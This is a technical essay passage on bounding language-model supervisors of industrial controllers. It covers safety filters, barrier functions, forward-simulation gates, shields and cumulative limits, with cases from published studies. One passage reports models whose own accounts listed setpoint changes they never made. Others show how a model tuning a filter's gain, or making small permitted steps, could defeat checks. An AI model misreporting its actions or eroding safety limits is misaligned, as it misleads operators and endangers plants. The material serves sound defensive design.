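The trial also does not separate a slow supervisor from a fast inner loop. The controllers act only once every five minutes, the same interval at which the model makes its choice, and nothing corrects the action in between.

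### What waiting can't fix

A dwell time limits how often a setting can change, so it does not correct a setting that stays wrong. Suppose the hot-water tank moves 63% of the way to a new setpoint in 20 minutes. If the model sets the target 15 degrees too high for a single five-minute interval, the water warms by about 3.3 degrees and then cools again. If it makes the same mistake at every update, the water is about 14 degrees too hot after an hour. Slow plants average out random errors but not a steady bias, and a bias that grows in small permitted steps also passes the timing checks.

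Waiting also protects less when the plant is as slow as the supervisor. The mass needs about 3.5 seconds between changes of gain. A plant that behaves the same way but 300 times more slowly swings about once every half hour and needs more than 17 minutes between changes. If a supervisor that updates every five minutes alternated between the two gains at each update, the plant's swing would grow by a factor of 1.5 every ten minutes. A dwell time has to be long compared with the time the plant takes to settle, and being long compared with the inner controller's one-second steps is not enough.

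On such a plant, the supervisor can also cause oscillations by changing only a setpoint. Suppose the supervisor wants water at 60 °C from a distant tap, where it arrives one degree too cold. Every five minutes it raises the tank's setpoint by whatever shortfall it sees, or lowers it by the excess, but a change takes 15 minutes to reach the tap. The supervisor therefore makes the same one-degree correction three times before it sees any result. At successive updates, the water at the tap is off by

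−1, −1, −1, 0, 1, 2, 2, 1, −1, −3, −4

degrees, and the swings keep growing until the setpoint reaches the limits of its range. All the setpoints were admissible, they were five minutes apart, and the tank's inner controller followed each of them correctly. The instability is in the outer loop, which runs through the supervisor itself. If the supervisor waited 15 minutes between corrections, the first one would be right and it would need no others.

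## Safety filters and fallback controllers

Certifying a range of settings, or a wait between changes, takes a separate calculation for each kind of parameter. A *safety filter* is a more direct way to make premise 3 true. It is fixed code that reads the plant's state and alters or blocks any command that would take the plant out of its safe set. The filter handles a bad command the same way whether it comes from poorly chosen gains or from a setpoint that moves at the wrong moment, so the proof no longer has to cover every sequence of parameters. The proof must show that a safe command always exists and that the filter will find it.

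### A simple controller in reserve

Lui Sha published a design called *Simplex* in 2001. Crenshaw's dissertation (2008) describes it as an architecture that switches between a high-performance subsystem and a high-assurance one. The high-performance subsystem can be too complicated to verify, while the high-assurance one does the job less well but engineers can prove that it works.

The switching code only has to check whether the simple controller could still keep the plant safe after a command from the complex controller. The states from which the simple controller can do this form the *recoverable region*, which is often smaller than the safe set. The switching code can't determine whether the command is the best one.

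The unstable plant from the discussion of predictive control shows the difference between the safe set and the recoverable region. Its deviation doubles at each step unless a push of up to 5 counteracts it. The safe set extends to a deviation of 10, but the recoverable region ends at 5, where the strongest push can only keep the deviation from growing. Code that waits until the deviation is close to 10 therefore switches too late. It should accept a command only if the next deviation will be at most 5. At a deviation of 3, a push of 0 would lead to 6, so the code discards that command and the simple controller pushes back with the full 5, which brings the deviation to 1.

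This check also makes rapid switching safe. Every step ends inside the region, whichever controller chose it, so no pattern of switches can drive the plant out of it. The plant may still run badly if the supervisor keeps triggering the fallback.

When a language model is the supervisor, the complex part is the inner controller plus the settings the model has chosen. The fallback can be a second copy of that controller with settings the model can't change. For the three stirred tanks, a Kp of 1 and a Ki of 0.3 would work, because that pair is stable at both full and half flow. *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* describes a similar design by Cui and colleagues for a controller trained by reinforcement learning. Its supervisory layer accepts the controller's action only if the action meets fixed stability and safety conditions. Otherwise, a predictive controller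 or a stabilising fallback takes over.

### A barrier for the water level

A *control barrier function* slows the plant down as it approaches a limit. The designer picks a function h of the plant's state that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to Nagumo, who showed in the 1940s that a plant stays in such a set exactly when h never decreases at the edge. The modern rule applies everywhere in the set:

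h' ≥ −α(h)

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, so the permitted speed of approach shrinks with the remaining distance. The filter applies the command nearest to the controller's that satisfies this rule, so a command that already satisfies it passes unchanged.

Suppose a water tank has a level limit of 2 m and the water stands at 1.9 m. With h = 2 − level and α(h) = a·h, the rule becomes

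rise rate ≤ a(2 − level)

If a is 5 per second, the water may rise at most at 0.5 m/s now, at 0.05 m/s when it reaches 1.99 m, and not at all at 2 m. If the filter checks continuously, any positive a is safe, because the gap below the limit can shrink no faster than e^(−at) and so never reaches zero.

Real code checks at intervals. If it checks once a second and the pump holds its rate between checks, the water can rise at 0.5 m/s for a whole second and reach 2.4 m. In the worst case, an interval of length T multiplies the gap by 1 − aT. To keep the gap from becoming negative, aT must be at most 1, so with a check every second, a can be at most 1 per second.

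A weak pump makes the mistake less serious. If the pump can raise the level no faster than 1 cm/s and a is 5, the water can pass the limit by at most 8 mm.

### A filter that the model can tune

An operator might complain that the tank fills too slowly near the top. A language model with access to the filter's gain a could respond by raising it from 0.5 to 5. The filter would still run, and every command would satisfy its rule when checked, but the water could reach 2.4 m. A model that can tune a filter can therefore defeat it, unless the designers have certified an admissible set for a, as they should for any other gain.

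For this tank, the upper end of the range for a is 1. If a never exceeds 1, the water stays at or below the limit however often the model changes a, so the designer needs no dwell time. But T has to be the longest interval that can occur between checks. If a is 1 and a busy computer skips one check, the water can rise from 1.9 m to 2.1 m. Allowing for one skipped check lowers the maximum to 0.5.

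The range for a also needs a lower end if water can enter that the filter doesn't account for. Suppose an unmetered pipe raises the level by 2 cm/s, and the pump can remove water as well as add it. The level can settle 0.02/a metres above the limit, which is 4 cm when a is 0.5 and 20 cm when a is 0.1. If the tank overflows at 2.1 m, a must be at least 0.2, so the certified range is 0.2 to 0.5. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives general conditions under which a disturbed plant stays within a somewhat enlarged safe set.

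*Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* describes a driving simulation in which a language model goes beyond tuning and writes barrier functions from scratch for an adaptive controller to use. Different functions for the same lane-tracking requirement gave overlapping trajectories, because the controller works with the probability of staying safe and depends little on the exact form of the function. More advanced models wrote valid functions more often, but code still has to reject the invalid ones. The result also assumes that the requirement is already fixed. If the model could choose which lane counts as safe, a valid function could keep the car in the wrong lane.

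### Limits that respond late

The tank is an easy case because the pump changes the rise rate directly. For the mass on the rail, the distance to the right-hand wall is h = 2.4 − x, which changes at the rate −x'. The setpoint r affects only the acceleration, so it doesn't appear in that rate, and the basic rule can't restrict it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives an example in which this remains true even with unlimited actuators.

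Ames and colleagues solve the problem by applying the rule more than once. For the mass, the first application requires h' + h to be positive or zero. The second treats that sum as a new barrier. With a gain k of 1, the two steps reduce to a simple limit on the setpoint:

r ≤ 2.4 − 1.8x'

The faster the mass approaches the right-hand wall, the lower the setpoint must be. When the supervisor moves the setpoint from −1 to 1, the filter lets the mass accelerate, lowers the setpoint to about 0.17 when the mass is moving fastest, and then lets the setpoint return to 1. The mass peaks at 1.76 instead of the 2.46 it would have reached without the filter. A mirror-image rule protects the left-hand wall.

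The filter cannot brake hard enough if it needs setpoints outside the permitted range. That doesn't happen here, because a mass that starts at rest between the walls never exceeds a speed of about 1.8 under these two rules. The filter therefore never needs a setpoint beyond −1 or 1, whatever the supervisor requests. This calculation assumes k = 1. The filter brakes through the same pull that moves the mass, so a supervisor that can lower k can weaken the braking.

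Some plants have actuators too weak to keep them inside the permitted set from every state in it. For these plants, Ames and colleagues describe a way to build h from a backup manoeuvre. For each state, h is the smallest clearance the plant would have if it began the manoeuvre immediately. For example, a car that is travelling at 20 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s² needs 25 m to stop. If a wall is 30 m ahead, h is 5 m, but if the wall is 20 m ahead, h is −5 m, even though the car hasn't hit anything yet. The states where h is positive are the recoverable region of a Simplex design whose fallback is full braking.

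### Simulating before accepting

When nobody can find a suitable h, the code can simulate what a proposed setting would do. The forward-simulation gate in Rosenthal's distillation system works this way. For each proposal, the gate copies the column's complete state and simulates the next 30 minutes with the new purity targets, the inner controller active and the feed disturbance held at its present value. If the simulated run breaks any of nine limits on purity, liquid holdups, flows and actuators, the gate blocks the proposal and substitutes the last targets it accepted. It also blocks the proposal if the simulation fails. The gate has no learned component, so an engineer can reproduce every decision, and the log records how close the simulated run came to each limit.

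In these experiments the plant is a simulation, and the gate makes its predictions with a copy of the same program, so they can be wrong only about future disturbances and the supervisor's later decisions. A gate on a real column would not have this advantage, because the column would differ from its model in many small ways and its sensors wouldn't measure the composition on every stage.

A limited horizon causes a separate problem, because a setting that passes a 30-minute simulation can still become unsafe if it is kept. Suppose an accepted setting makes the level in the water tank rise by 1 cm a minute from 1.5 m. For the first 20 minutes, each simulation ends at or below the 2 m limit, so the gate accepts the setting every five minutes. After 25 minutes the water stands at 1.75 m, the simulation ends at 2.05 m, and the gate blocks the proposal. It then substitutes the last accepted setting,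 which is the same one, and the tank reaches its limit 25 minutes later.

A check on controller gains needs further assumptions. *A Physics-Informed Framework* accepts a set of PID gains if the simulated output settles within 5% of the setpoint, overshoots by less than 15% and ends within 1% of the target. These criteria apply to a setpoint response on one model of the plant, so meeting them is weak evidence that the controller will perform well at another flow rate or if its gains change halfway through the response.

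### Command governors and predictive filters

A *command governor* avoids the short-horizon problem by checking whether a setpoint would be safe if it were held forever. For the mass with k = 1, it calculates the motion that a constant setpoint would produce. It then applies the setpoint closest to the requested one that keeps the mass between the walls.

When the mass rests at −1 and the supervisor commands 1, the governor first limits the command to about 0.96, because 1 would send the mass into the wall. It raises the command to 1 later in the swing. If the supervisor commands −1 just as the mass peaks near 2.39, the governor allows only −0.38. The well-timed changes that built up a large swing in the previous section therefore don't do so here.

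The governor always has at least one safe option, which is to leave the setpoint alone, because it accepted that setpoint only after predicting that the mass would stay within its limits indefinitely. This guarantee requires a correct model, a bound on any disturbance, and a constant k. If the supervisor changes k, the old prediction no longer applies and leaving the setpoint alone may not be safe.

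Predictive safety filters apply the same idea to individual commands. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, designed theirs for controllers that learn by trial and error, but point out that the commands could equally come from a human driver. At each step, the filter does the following:

1. It receives the proposed command.
2. It searches for a plan of N steps that stays within all the limits and ends in a *terminal safe set*, where a known controller can keep the plant safe from then on. Among these plans, it picks the one whose first command is closest to the proposal.
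3. It applies the first command and discards the rest, unless it needs them later.
4. If no new plan exists at the next step, it can follow the remainder of the old one into the terminal set.

If the plant that doubles its deviation is at a deviation of 3 and the supervisor proposes a push of 0, the filter would change the push to −1. This takes the plant to 5, where it can still be held. Simplex would have applied the fallback's push of −5. The filter changes the supervisor's choice less, but it lets the plant reach the edge of the recoverable region.

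If the model of the plant is wrong, the filter may be unable to bring the plant back from that edge. For example, if a worn actuator delivers only 90% of each push, a plant at 5 goes to 5.5, 6.5, 8.5 and 12.5, even with the strongest push. To allow for this wear, the designers would have to shrink the region to between −4.5 and 4.5 and assume the weaker push in every prediction. At a deviation of 3, the filter would then apply −1.67.

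Wabersich and Zeilinger do this systematically by tightening the limits along the plan, leaving more room for error further ahead. They prove that, for any amount of tightening, the plant stays safe with a chosen probability if the model error is small enough and a plan exists at the start. They suggest finding the permissible error by simulating many cases. They demonstrated the filter in simulation with a procedure that had to learn to swing a pendulum from hanging down to standing upright, at 180 degrees, without passing 185. The procedure succeeded after eight attempts, about 30 seconds of simulated time, without breaking a limit. It did break the limits when it ran without the filter.

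### A shield for a walking robot

Some safety rules concern the order of events more than physical limits. For example, a robot must not jump when its battery is low, and it must slow down after running fast. Engineers can write such rules in *temporal logic*, which adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. A program can then turn the rules into a *shield* that corrects any action that would break them.

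In *SafeTap* (2026), Rodríguez and Sánchez built a shield for a simulated four-legged robot. A person or a planning model gives instructions such as "trot slowly and turn left". Claude Sonnet 4.5 translates each instruction into a 17-bit action that specifies the gait, the speed from 0 to 15, the turning direction and the foot contacts. Another 20 bits describe the terrain, slope, obstacles, wind and battery. One of the shield's rules limits the speed to 3 on slippery ground, and another forbids galloping on steep slopes.

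The synthesis program treats the problem as a game between the shield and an opponent that controls the terrain and weather and can choose any readings the designers consider possible. If the shield has a strategy that obeys the rules whatever the opponent does, the program stores it as a finite-state machine. While the robot walks, the shield only has to look up its current state and inputs in a table. It passes safe actions and replaces unsafe ones. The language models can't bypass the shield, so the rules hold even if a hostile program replaces the models, as the substitution test requires.

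Rodríguez and Sánchez ran 120 scenarios on each of four simulated robots, with 1,000 steps or 20 seconds per scenario. Without the shield, the robots broke the rules 495 times under human commands and 560 times under a planning model. When the planning model also received explanations of what it had done wrong, the count fell to 356. With the shield, there were no violations in any of the three cases.

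The zeros confirm that the software enforces its rules, but not that the robot stays upright. In a separate test with odd commands such as "let's dance like a kangaroo", the unshielded robots became unstable 104 times, but the results include no corresponding count for the shielded ones. The shield lowered the average speed setting from 10.95 to 7.08, which probably helps stability. It also intervened about 7% of the time, although the unshielded robots broke a rule in fewer than one step in a thousand. The two figures may measure different things, or the shield may have to act well before a violation.

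The reported timing is harder to believe. The shield took about 0.1 milliseconds per step, which is plausible for a table lookup. The model's translation supposedly took 3.6 milliseconds, but a hosted language model usually needs hundreds of times longer. The experiment also assumes a new command at every step, or 50 a second, which no human operator could provide.

The choice of rules matters too. A rule that a robot must eventually slow down after reaching high speed sets no deadline, so the robot could run at full speed for an entire 20-second trial without breaking it. A designer who wants the robot to slow down within two seconds has to write that limit into the rule.

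### A language model with a verifier in traffic

In an early attempt to combine a language model with a safety check, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 choose a lane on a simulated three-lane highway (*Empowering Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models*). An MPC controller then looked for a path in that lane that avoided every other car. Because the other cars' movements were uncertain, the controller kept clear of the full range of positions predicted for each one.

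The MPC also checked each lane GPT-4 chose. If it found a path, the car followed it for five control steps before GPT-4 chose again. If it found none, the code reported the failure to GPT-4 and prompted it for another lane. If every choice failed, the car stayed in its lane and braked.

The car with the verifier had no collisions in five runs totalling 1,500 control steps. An earlier system, DriveLikeAHuman, crashed in four of its five runs, and a failed model call spoiled the fifth. The car with the verifier was also slightly faster, averaging 34.3 m/s against 31.9 m/s. Its delay averaged 1.7 seconds, compared with 55.5 seconds for DriveLikeAHuman, but at its average speed it would still travel 58 metres in that time. Wang, Jiao and colleagues concede that neither delay is realistic for actual driving.

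Five runs without a collision are weak evidence of safety, because even a system with a 45% chance of a collision in each run would complete all five without one about one time in twenty. The substitution test would replace GPT-4 with a program that always picks the most dangerous lane.

The fallback controller has weaknesses too. It brakes hard enough to match the leading car's speed by the time it reaches that car's current position. At 34 m/s, with a car doing 24 m/s about 30 metres ahead, this requires braking at 9.7 m/s², about as much as good tyres can deliver on a dry road. The controller also does not account for the car behind. Wang, Jiao and colleagues justify this by saying that their car usually drives faster than the others, but that is no longer true once it brakes. They mention that a more cautious version could take the car behind into account.

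Later systems keep the basic arrangement. *SanDRA* (2025) uses reachability analysis to make a language model's driving decisions safe. *LVLM-MPC Collaboration for Autonomous Driving* (2025) criticises earlier designs that don't tell the language model when its plan is infeasible, arguing that their safety still depends on the quality of the plans. This feedback helps the car make progress, but a hard limit on the model's influence must hold even if the model ignores the feedback.

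### When no safe command exists

A filter can only choose among the commands that the actuators can carry out. Suppose the water tank has an inlet valve but no way to remove water, and a second pipe starts raising the level at 8 cm/s. When the level is 1.9 m and a is 0.5, the rule permits a rise of at most 5 cm/s. The level rises at 8 cm/s even with the valve closed, so no command satisfies the rule. The optimisation inside the filter has no solution, and the designers must decide beforehand what the valve should do in this case. Closing it is the obvious choice for a tank, but in many plants it isn't clear which command to choose.

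Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, show how to look for such conflicts in advance. For linear plants whose safe sets have flat boundaries, they derive tests that certify a region where a safe command always exists. They also identify conflicts that no choice of filter gain can remove. Before letting a model tune the filter, a designer could run these tests over the whole tuning range.

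An inaccurate plant model can produce the same failure without warning. In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) acknowledge that small deviations from the model can make a predictive filter fail. They add a second optimisation problem with softened limits, which always has a solution and steers the plant back towards states where the original filter works. This helps if the plant can still reach those states. On the doubling plant, where the strongest push is 5, a deviation of 5.5 grows whatever push the software applies.

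A filter can also learn a better model of the plant as it runs. *Neural Barriers* (2026) tested this in physical experiments. When the dynamics changed drastically, a barrier controller designed for uncertain dynamics violated its safety limit because its correction to the model wasn't accurate enough. A neural network that kept learning from new measurements did better, but when it had to learn entirely during the run, its predictions took about 35 seconds to closely match the measurements. A plant that can reach its safety limit sooner than that needs other protection while the network learns.

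Most of these designs also assume that the fallback controller can bring the plant to a safe state. A car can stop, though it may have to move somewhere safer first, while an aircraft's fallback controller has to keep it flying. The plant must be able to stay in the safe state until a person arrives. A freezer that has been switched off, for example, may stay cold enough for only a few hours.

### Protection on separate equipment

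All the mechanisms described here rely on measurements. If the level sensor in the water tank sticks at 1.5 m, the filter calculates a gap of half a metre and, with *a* = 0.5, lets the water rise at up to 25 cm/s until the tank overflows. A forward-simulation gate doesn't help if it starts from the same reading. In *SafeTap*, the shield and the language model receive the same sensor data, so if a sensor registers ice as flat ground, both have the wrong input.

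The usual remedy is a second device with its own sensor. For the tank, it could be a float switch at 1.95 m that cuts power to the pump. IEC 61511, the process industries' standard for such protective systems, calls for keeping them separate from ordinary control, because a shared fault can disable both. Suppose the control system would overfill the tank once in ten years, and the protection fails one time in a hundred when needed. If the failures are independent, the tank overflows once in 1,000 years. But if a fifth of the control failures come from a level sensor that the protection also uses, the tank overflows about once in 48 years. Making the protective logic more reliable would then barely reduce the overflow rate.

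A language-model supervisor can also make the calculation wrong because the figure of once in ten years describes faults in ordinary equipment. A model that keeps choosing high setpoints might bring the water up to the float switch every week. If the switch still fails one time in a hundred, the tank would overflow about once every two years. A filter that stops the water below the switch is therefore still useful, because it keeps the system from relying on its last line of protection in normal operation.

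The aviation standard ASTM F3269 covers a related arrangement called *run-time assurance*, in which trusted functions limit what a complex function can do to an aircraft. Because the complex function may do anything, developers must show that the trusted functions work, including the monitor, the switch, the backup controller and the sensors they read.

Separate equipment also prevents the supervisor from changing the protection's limits. A float switch with a fixed position and its own wiring has no software threshold to rewrite, and protective software should have no connection through which the supervisor could change it.

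## Harm from settings that each pass the checks

Suppose the checking code lets a supervisor change a controller gain by at most 1% at each five-minute update but sets no upper limit on the gain. Each change has little effect, but a day has 288 updates, and 1.01²⁸⁸ is about 17.6, so repeated increases can raise a Kp of 0.5 to 8.8 in a day. The three stirred tanks are unstable at any Kp above 8, so the limit on each step delays instability but doesn't prevent it.

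When a check measures each step from where the previous one ended, a series of permitted steps can add up to a harmful change. This gap can be hard to see, but an absolute maximum would close it. The MCAS software on the Boeing 737 MAX had this gap. It tilted the horizontal stabilizer to push the nose down when a sensor indicated too steep an angle to the airflow. According to the FAA, the US aviation regulator, each command in the original design moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount regardless of its current position. Several commands in a row could therefore move it so far that the pilots couldn't compensate with the elevator alone. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people.

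According to an international review quoted in Satcom Guru's *flawed assumptions pave path to disaster* (2019), Boeing judged several erroneous MCAS activations to be no worse than one because it assumed that the crew would re-trim the aircraft after each. The redesign allows one activation per event and, as AVweb's *737 MAX* reports, limits the total nose-down trim. MCAS did not use a language model, but a limit on each step a language model takes depends on the same assumption if it is safe only when someone undoes each step before the next.

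A check that compares each proposal with doing nothing can also fail to limit the total loss of safety margin. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) had language models respond to equipment faults in a simulated acetone plant. One of their checks simulates the next 30 minutes with and without the proposed action. The safety margin is 1 at normal operation and 0 at the nearest protective limit. The check rejects an action that would cross a limit or reduce the lowest margin by more than 0.2 compared with no action. Both simulations start from the current state, so earlier losses don't count. If the plant stays where each action leaves it, the check could accept five actions that each lower the margin by 0.19, taking it from 1 to 0.05. It would reject a sixth, but by then a small disturbance could shut the plant down.

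### A supervisor that helps and harms

Rosenthal's July 2026 study of the distillation column provides the best evidence of such drift in a language model. The specification calls for a top product with 99% of the lighter component and a bottom product with 1%. Rosenthal compared four configurations:

1. PID controllers with fixed targets
2. a linear MPC with fixed targets
3. the same MPC, with a language model setting its targets every five minutes
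4. the third configuration plus the forward-simulation gate

The language model was DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The main performance comparison, between the second and third configurations, covered 16 combinations of feed flow and feed composition away from the column's normal operating point. Each combination ran ten times with different random seeds, and each run lasted one simulated hour. Rosenthal compares the 95th percentiles of the error, which is the deviation from the specification added up over the hour.

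In half of the runs, the column's flows suited the normal feed, but the column had to reach its specification with a different feed. The model reduced the MPC's error to about a third in these runs (a ratio of 0.351, with an upper confidence limit of 0.361). Rosenthal's explanation is that the MPC relies on a linear approximation of the column that fits poorly in these conditions, so a supervisor that can change the targets helps. A nonlinear MPC, or one that adapts to the operating point, might have done as well without the model, but the study included neither. About 416 of the 800 runs of this kind failed, so the ratio presumably describes only the runs that finished.

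In the other half, the column started on specification and had to stay there when the feed changed. The model's error was 10.18 times that of the MPC alone, with an upper confidence limit of 16.03. In a smaller comparison at the normal operating point, the MPC did better without the model on three of four feed disturbances. When the model supervised the PID controllers instead, it did worse on all four than those controllers did with fixed targets. Rosenthal recommends leaving routine regulation to the MPC and using the model, with the gate, only when the column needs new targets.

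### A target that follows the plant

Some of the worst results occurred when the model took a disturbed composition as its new target. It did this in six of ten runs at an operating point where the feed flow, already 20% above normal, rose by a further 20% and the bottom product became less pure. The column then moved further away, and at the next update the model adopted that composition too. In one run without the gate, the share of the lighter component in the bottom product was moving toward 69% instead of 1%. At a second operating point, the model followed the falling purity of the top product in the same way in five of ten runs.

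The gate accepted the first steps of this drift. Each time, it simulated 30 minutes with the proposed target held constant, and the column stayed within all nine limits. The danger came from the targets the model would choose next, which the gate didn't simulate. Later, when a proposal would have broken a purity limit within five minutes, the gate blocked it and substituted the last target it had accepted, which had already drifted.

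In the first evaluation, the gate blocked 48 of the 240 proposals at the two operating points. Seven of the 48 were attempts by the model to return to the specification, and blocking them kept the drifted target in place. In the case that Rosenthal describes in detail, the gate blocked the return because the simulation of it required a negative flow, which is impossible. When Rosenthal repeated the evaluation with fresh seeds, the gate blocked 47 proposals at these points, and none of them were returns to the specification. Whether the gate blocks a return therefore seems to depend on the path a particular run takes.

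The gate still prevented most of the damage. These are the errors at the first operating point:

| Configuration | Runs with drift | Median error | Worst error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, no gate | 6 of 10 | 6.40 | 11.46 |
| Original prompt, with gate | Contained by the gate | 0.49 | 0.774 |
| Clearer prompt, no gate | 0 of 10 | 0.126 | 0.126 |

Rosenthal reports the fall from 11.46 to 0.774 as a change in the 95th percentile, but with ten runs the 95th percentile is in effect the worst run. The gate stopped the drift but didn't reverse it. None of the runs that Rosenthal examined for recovery, with or without the gate, returned to within 0.001 of the specification during the hour.

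The original prompt didn't define the error that the model had to minimise, so the model could interpret the task as either holding the specification or following the plant. The clearer prompt in the last row added one instruction that removed the ambiguity, and the drift disappeared at both operating points. This worked better than the gate, but it doesn't limit what the model can do, because it works only if the model follows the instruction. It would have no effect on a random generator. The ten runs with the new prompt were also numerically identical, so they amount to little more than one observation of one disturbance.

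### What the gate blocked

Rosenthal then tested the gate more widely, at four operating points with five scenarios each. It blocked 590 of 1,839 proposals. By Rosenthal's count, 318 blocks were useful because they replaced an off-specification target with the specification, and 221 had no effect because they replaced the specification with itself. The other 51 ended the run because the gate had not yet accepted a target it could substitute.

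The 221 blocks without effect came from a flaw in the gate, which refused the specification as unsafe and then applied it anyway. This happened because the upper limit on the purity of the top product was 99%, the same as the specification. After a feed disturbance, the inner controller typically settled slightly above that limit, by 0.00004 to 0.0006 as a fraction. This put the column outside its safe set, so the gate rejected every proposal until the end of the run. The limit caused 534 of the 590 blocks. Premise 3 was false in these runs, although the violations were harmless.

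The same limit makes the 318 useful blocks less impressive. Most of them occurred when the purity was already at or above the limit, so the gate would probably have refused any proposal. They helped because the last accepted target happened to be the specification. The 318 must also include the 47 blocks that contained the drift, where the gate substituted a drifted target.

Of the 51 blocks that ended a run, 50 occurred at one operating point, where the specification failed the check in the first cycle of every run. Rosenthal points out that the column otherwise behaved well there. The other block occurred when the model's first proposal failed at one of the drift points, with no disturbance.

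Rosenthal reports that the gate intercepted 100% of the unsafe proposals, but warns that this result is guaranteed because the gate's own simulations define which proposals are unsafe. The first steps of the drift count as safe by that definition.

The study is a single-author preprint on one simulated column, and its main results come from one model. In a further 1,600 runs with a second model, Nemotron-3-Super, the error after feed disturbances was again higher than with the MPC alone, but by a different factor (1.7 to 2). Only 33 of that model's 800 attempts to reach the specification from the wrong flows finished, too few to confirm the favourable result. Rosenthal had seen the same drift earlier in a Nemotron model, but tested the clearer prompt only on DeepSeek.

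### Harm inside the safe set

The gated column could stay within its purity limits with nearly three times the specified amount of the lighter component in the bottom product. Whether this counts as harm depends on what the owner can sell, which the nine limits don't cover. This is a problem for premise 4, that the safe set excludes every outcome that matters. Vyas and Mercangöz write that their rule-based checks establish "compliance with an encoded action policy, not correctness of the policy itself."

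Their economic score covers losses that protective limits may not prevent. It counts energy use, gives no revenue for acetone below 90% purity, and deducts an assumed $20,000 for each plant stop. The protective system is working as intended when it stops the plant. But at $20,000 each, a supervisor that caused one stop every day would cost the owner $7.3 million a year, even if it never created a physical hazard.

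A supervisor can also sacrifice production for safety. In the simulated reactor of *From Detection to Action* (2026), the temperature gets too high and at some point further control action no longer helps. The model then reduces the inflow, so the reaction produces less heat and the temperature recovers, but the reactor makes less product. A run counted as successful if the code validated and applied a proposal before the model reached its retry limit. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 28 of 30 runs. Reducing the flow was sensible here, but this criterion doesn't account for lost production, so a supervisor that reduced the flow at the first sign of trouble could score just as well.

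Some designers add a separate check for quality. *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025) describes a system for machines that process long sheets of material between rollers. Its filter tests the operating limits in simulation and also compares control quality, because a language model may suggest changes that satisfy every limit but make the machine run worse.

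Wear and slow spoilage are harder to check because the harm builds up while every reading looks acceptable. Suppose the hot-water tank's supervisor alternates the setpoint between 55 and 60 °C at every update, and each change makes the heater's relay switch one extra time. That adds about 105,000 operations a year, enough to wear out a relay rated for 100,000, even though the water stays within its permitted range.

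Or suppose fish keeps for 300 days at −18 °C but only 60 days at −10 °C, and the designers define the safe set as any temperature below −8 °C. A supervisor that saves money by keeping the fish at −10 °C half of the time uses up

½ · 1/300 + ½ · 1/60 = 1/100

of its storage life each day. The fish then lasts 100 days instead of 300.

Designers can handle this kind of harm by adding it to the plant's state. For the freezer, the code would keep a running total of the storage life used, and the safe set would limit that total as well as the temperature. If the shop needs the fish to last 150 days, the supervisor may keep it at −10 °C for at most a quarter of the time. For the relay, the code would count switching operations. Premise 3 then covers accumulated harm too, but only the kinds that the designers thought to count.

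### When the model writes the specification

In some systems, the language model writes part of the safe set itself. In *LLM-Enhanced Symbolic Control for Safety-Critical Applications*, Bayat, Abate and colleagues (2025) combined ChatGPT-4o with software that builds a controller from a formal specification. The task was to steer a simulated vehicle to a target area without hitting obstacles. A person describes the surroundings in ordinary language, and the model turns the description into code that lists the boundaries, obstacles, starting point and target.

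The software divides the vehicle's possible positions and headings into a grid of cells. For each cell and each steering command, it calculates every cell the vehicle might reach. It deliberately overestimates this set, so the vehicle's real motion always stays within it. It then searches for commands that are certain to bring the vehicle to the target without entering an obstacle cell. If it finds them, the vehicle provably obeys the specification.

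The proof covers only the obstacles in the specification. If the model misplaces one, the controller may drive the vehicle through the real obstacle. Bayat and colleagues show an example of such a path.

The test covered 20 problems, each worded in three ways. The model gave 7 correct answers out of 60 when it had to find the route itself, 34 when it only wrote the specification, and 39 when a second instance of the model checked the code. Every mistake came from misunderstanding the description, and none of the answers contained a syntax error, so a schema check would have caught none of the mistakes.

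The paper's abstract gives a more favourable figure, a rise in the success rate from 20% to 80%, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of its three wordings worked. When each wording is counted separately, the rate rises from 12% to 65%, which is closer to what an operator who describes the task once would experience. Only half of the problems were solved with all three wordings.

The checking model stopped most of the wrong specifications, but a few got through. Bayat and colleagues limited the exchange to two rounds because in longer exchanges, the first model sometimes wrote wrong code that looked valid enough to pass. They acknowledge that the approach lacks formal guarantees, even though the controller software can provide them for a given specification.

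A safer design would divide the specification. The obstacles would come from a survey of the building, stored in a file that the model can't write to, and the model would choose only the target area. If the model misunderstood the request, the vehicle would go to the wrong place but wouldn't hit a shelf on the way. The proof would again hold for any model output, as long as the survey is correct and every permitted target is acceptable.

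### Measuring from a fixed point

A cumulative limit can be used alongside a limit on each step to restrict the total change. Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, used one on a real air-handling plant that dries air for a test chamber. Their checking code sets absolute limits, limits the change per step, per hour and in total, and requires a wait between changes. In 14 live runs, it refused 25 of the models' 61 commands. Nine exceeded the cumulative limit, only one exceeded the step limit, and the other 15 tried to change a setpoint that the run didn't allow the model to change.

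The cumulative limit also restricted useful changes. In one task, a model had to raise the supply-air temperature enough to warm the chamber by about 0.6 °C. The permitted range of 15 to 21 °C would have allowed the chamber to warm by about 1 °C, but the cumulative limit of 3 °C reduced this to about 0.5 °C. That was enough to enter the target band, which began at a rise of 0.3 °C, but not to reach its middle. In one run, the model kept submitting increases after it had used up its allowance, and the test ended after five refusals in a row.

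The effect of a limit on total setpoint change depends as much on where the change is measured from as on the size of the limit. If the count restarts every day from the current setpoint, a limit of 3 °C still lets the supply air go from 15 to 21 °C in two days. The code must also keep the count itself rather than rely on the model's reports, which in at least four of the 14 runs included setpoint changes that the model had never made.

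A better starting point is the operator's specification, in a place where the model can't change it. The code can also make every departure from it temporary. Let d be the distance between the current setpoint and the operator's, and let the model request a change s of at most 0.5 °C in either direction at each update. The code then applies

dₖ₊₁ = 0.9·dₖ + sₖ

The departure d can't exceed 0.5/(1 − 0.9), or 5 °C, even if the model keeps requesting changes in one direction. If the model stops sending requests or returns only invalid replies, s is zero and d halves about every half hour. Without the factor of 0.9, repeated requests in one direction could move the setpoint by 144 °C in a day.

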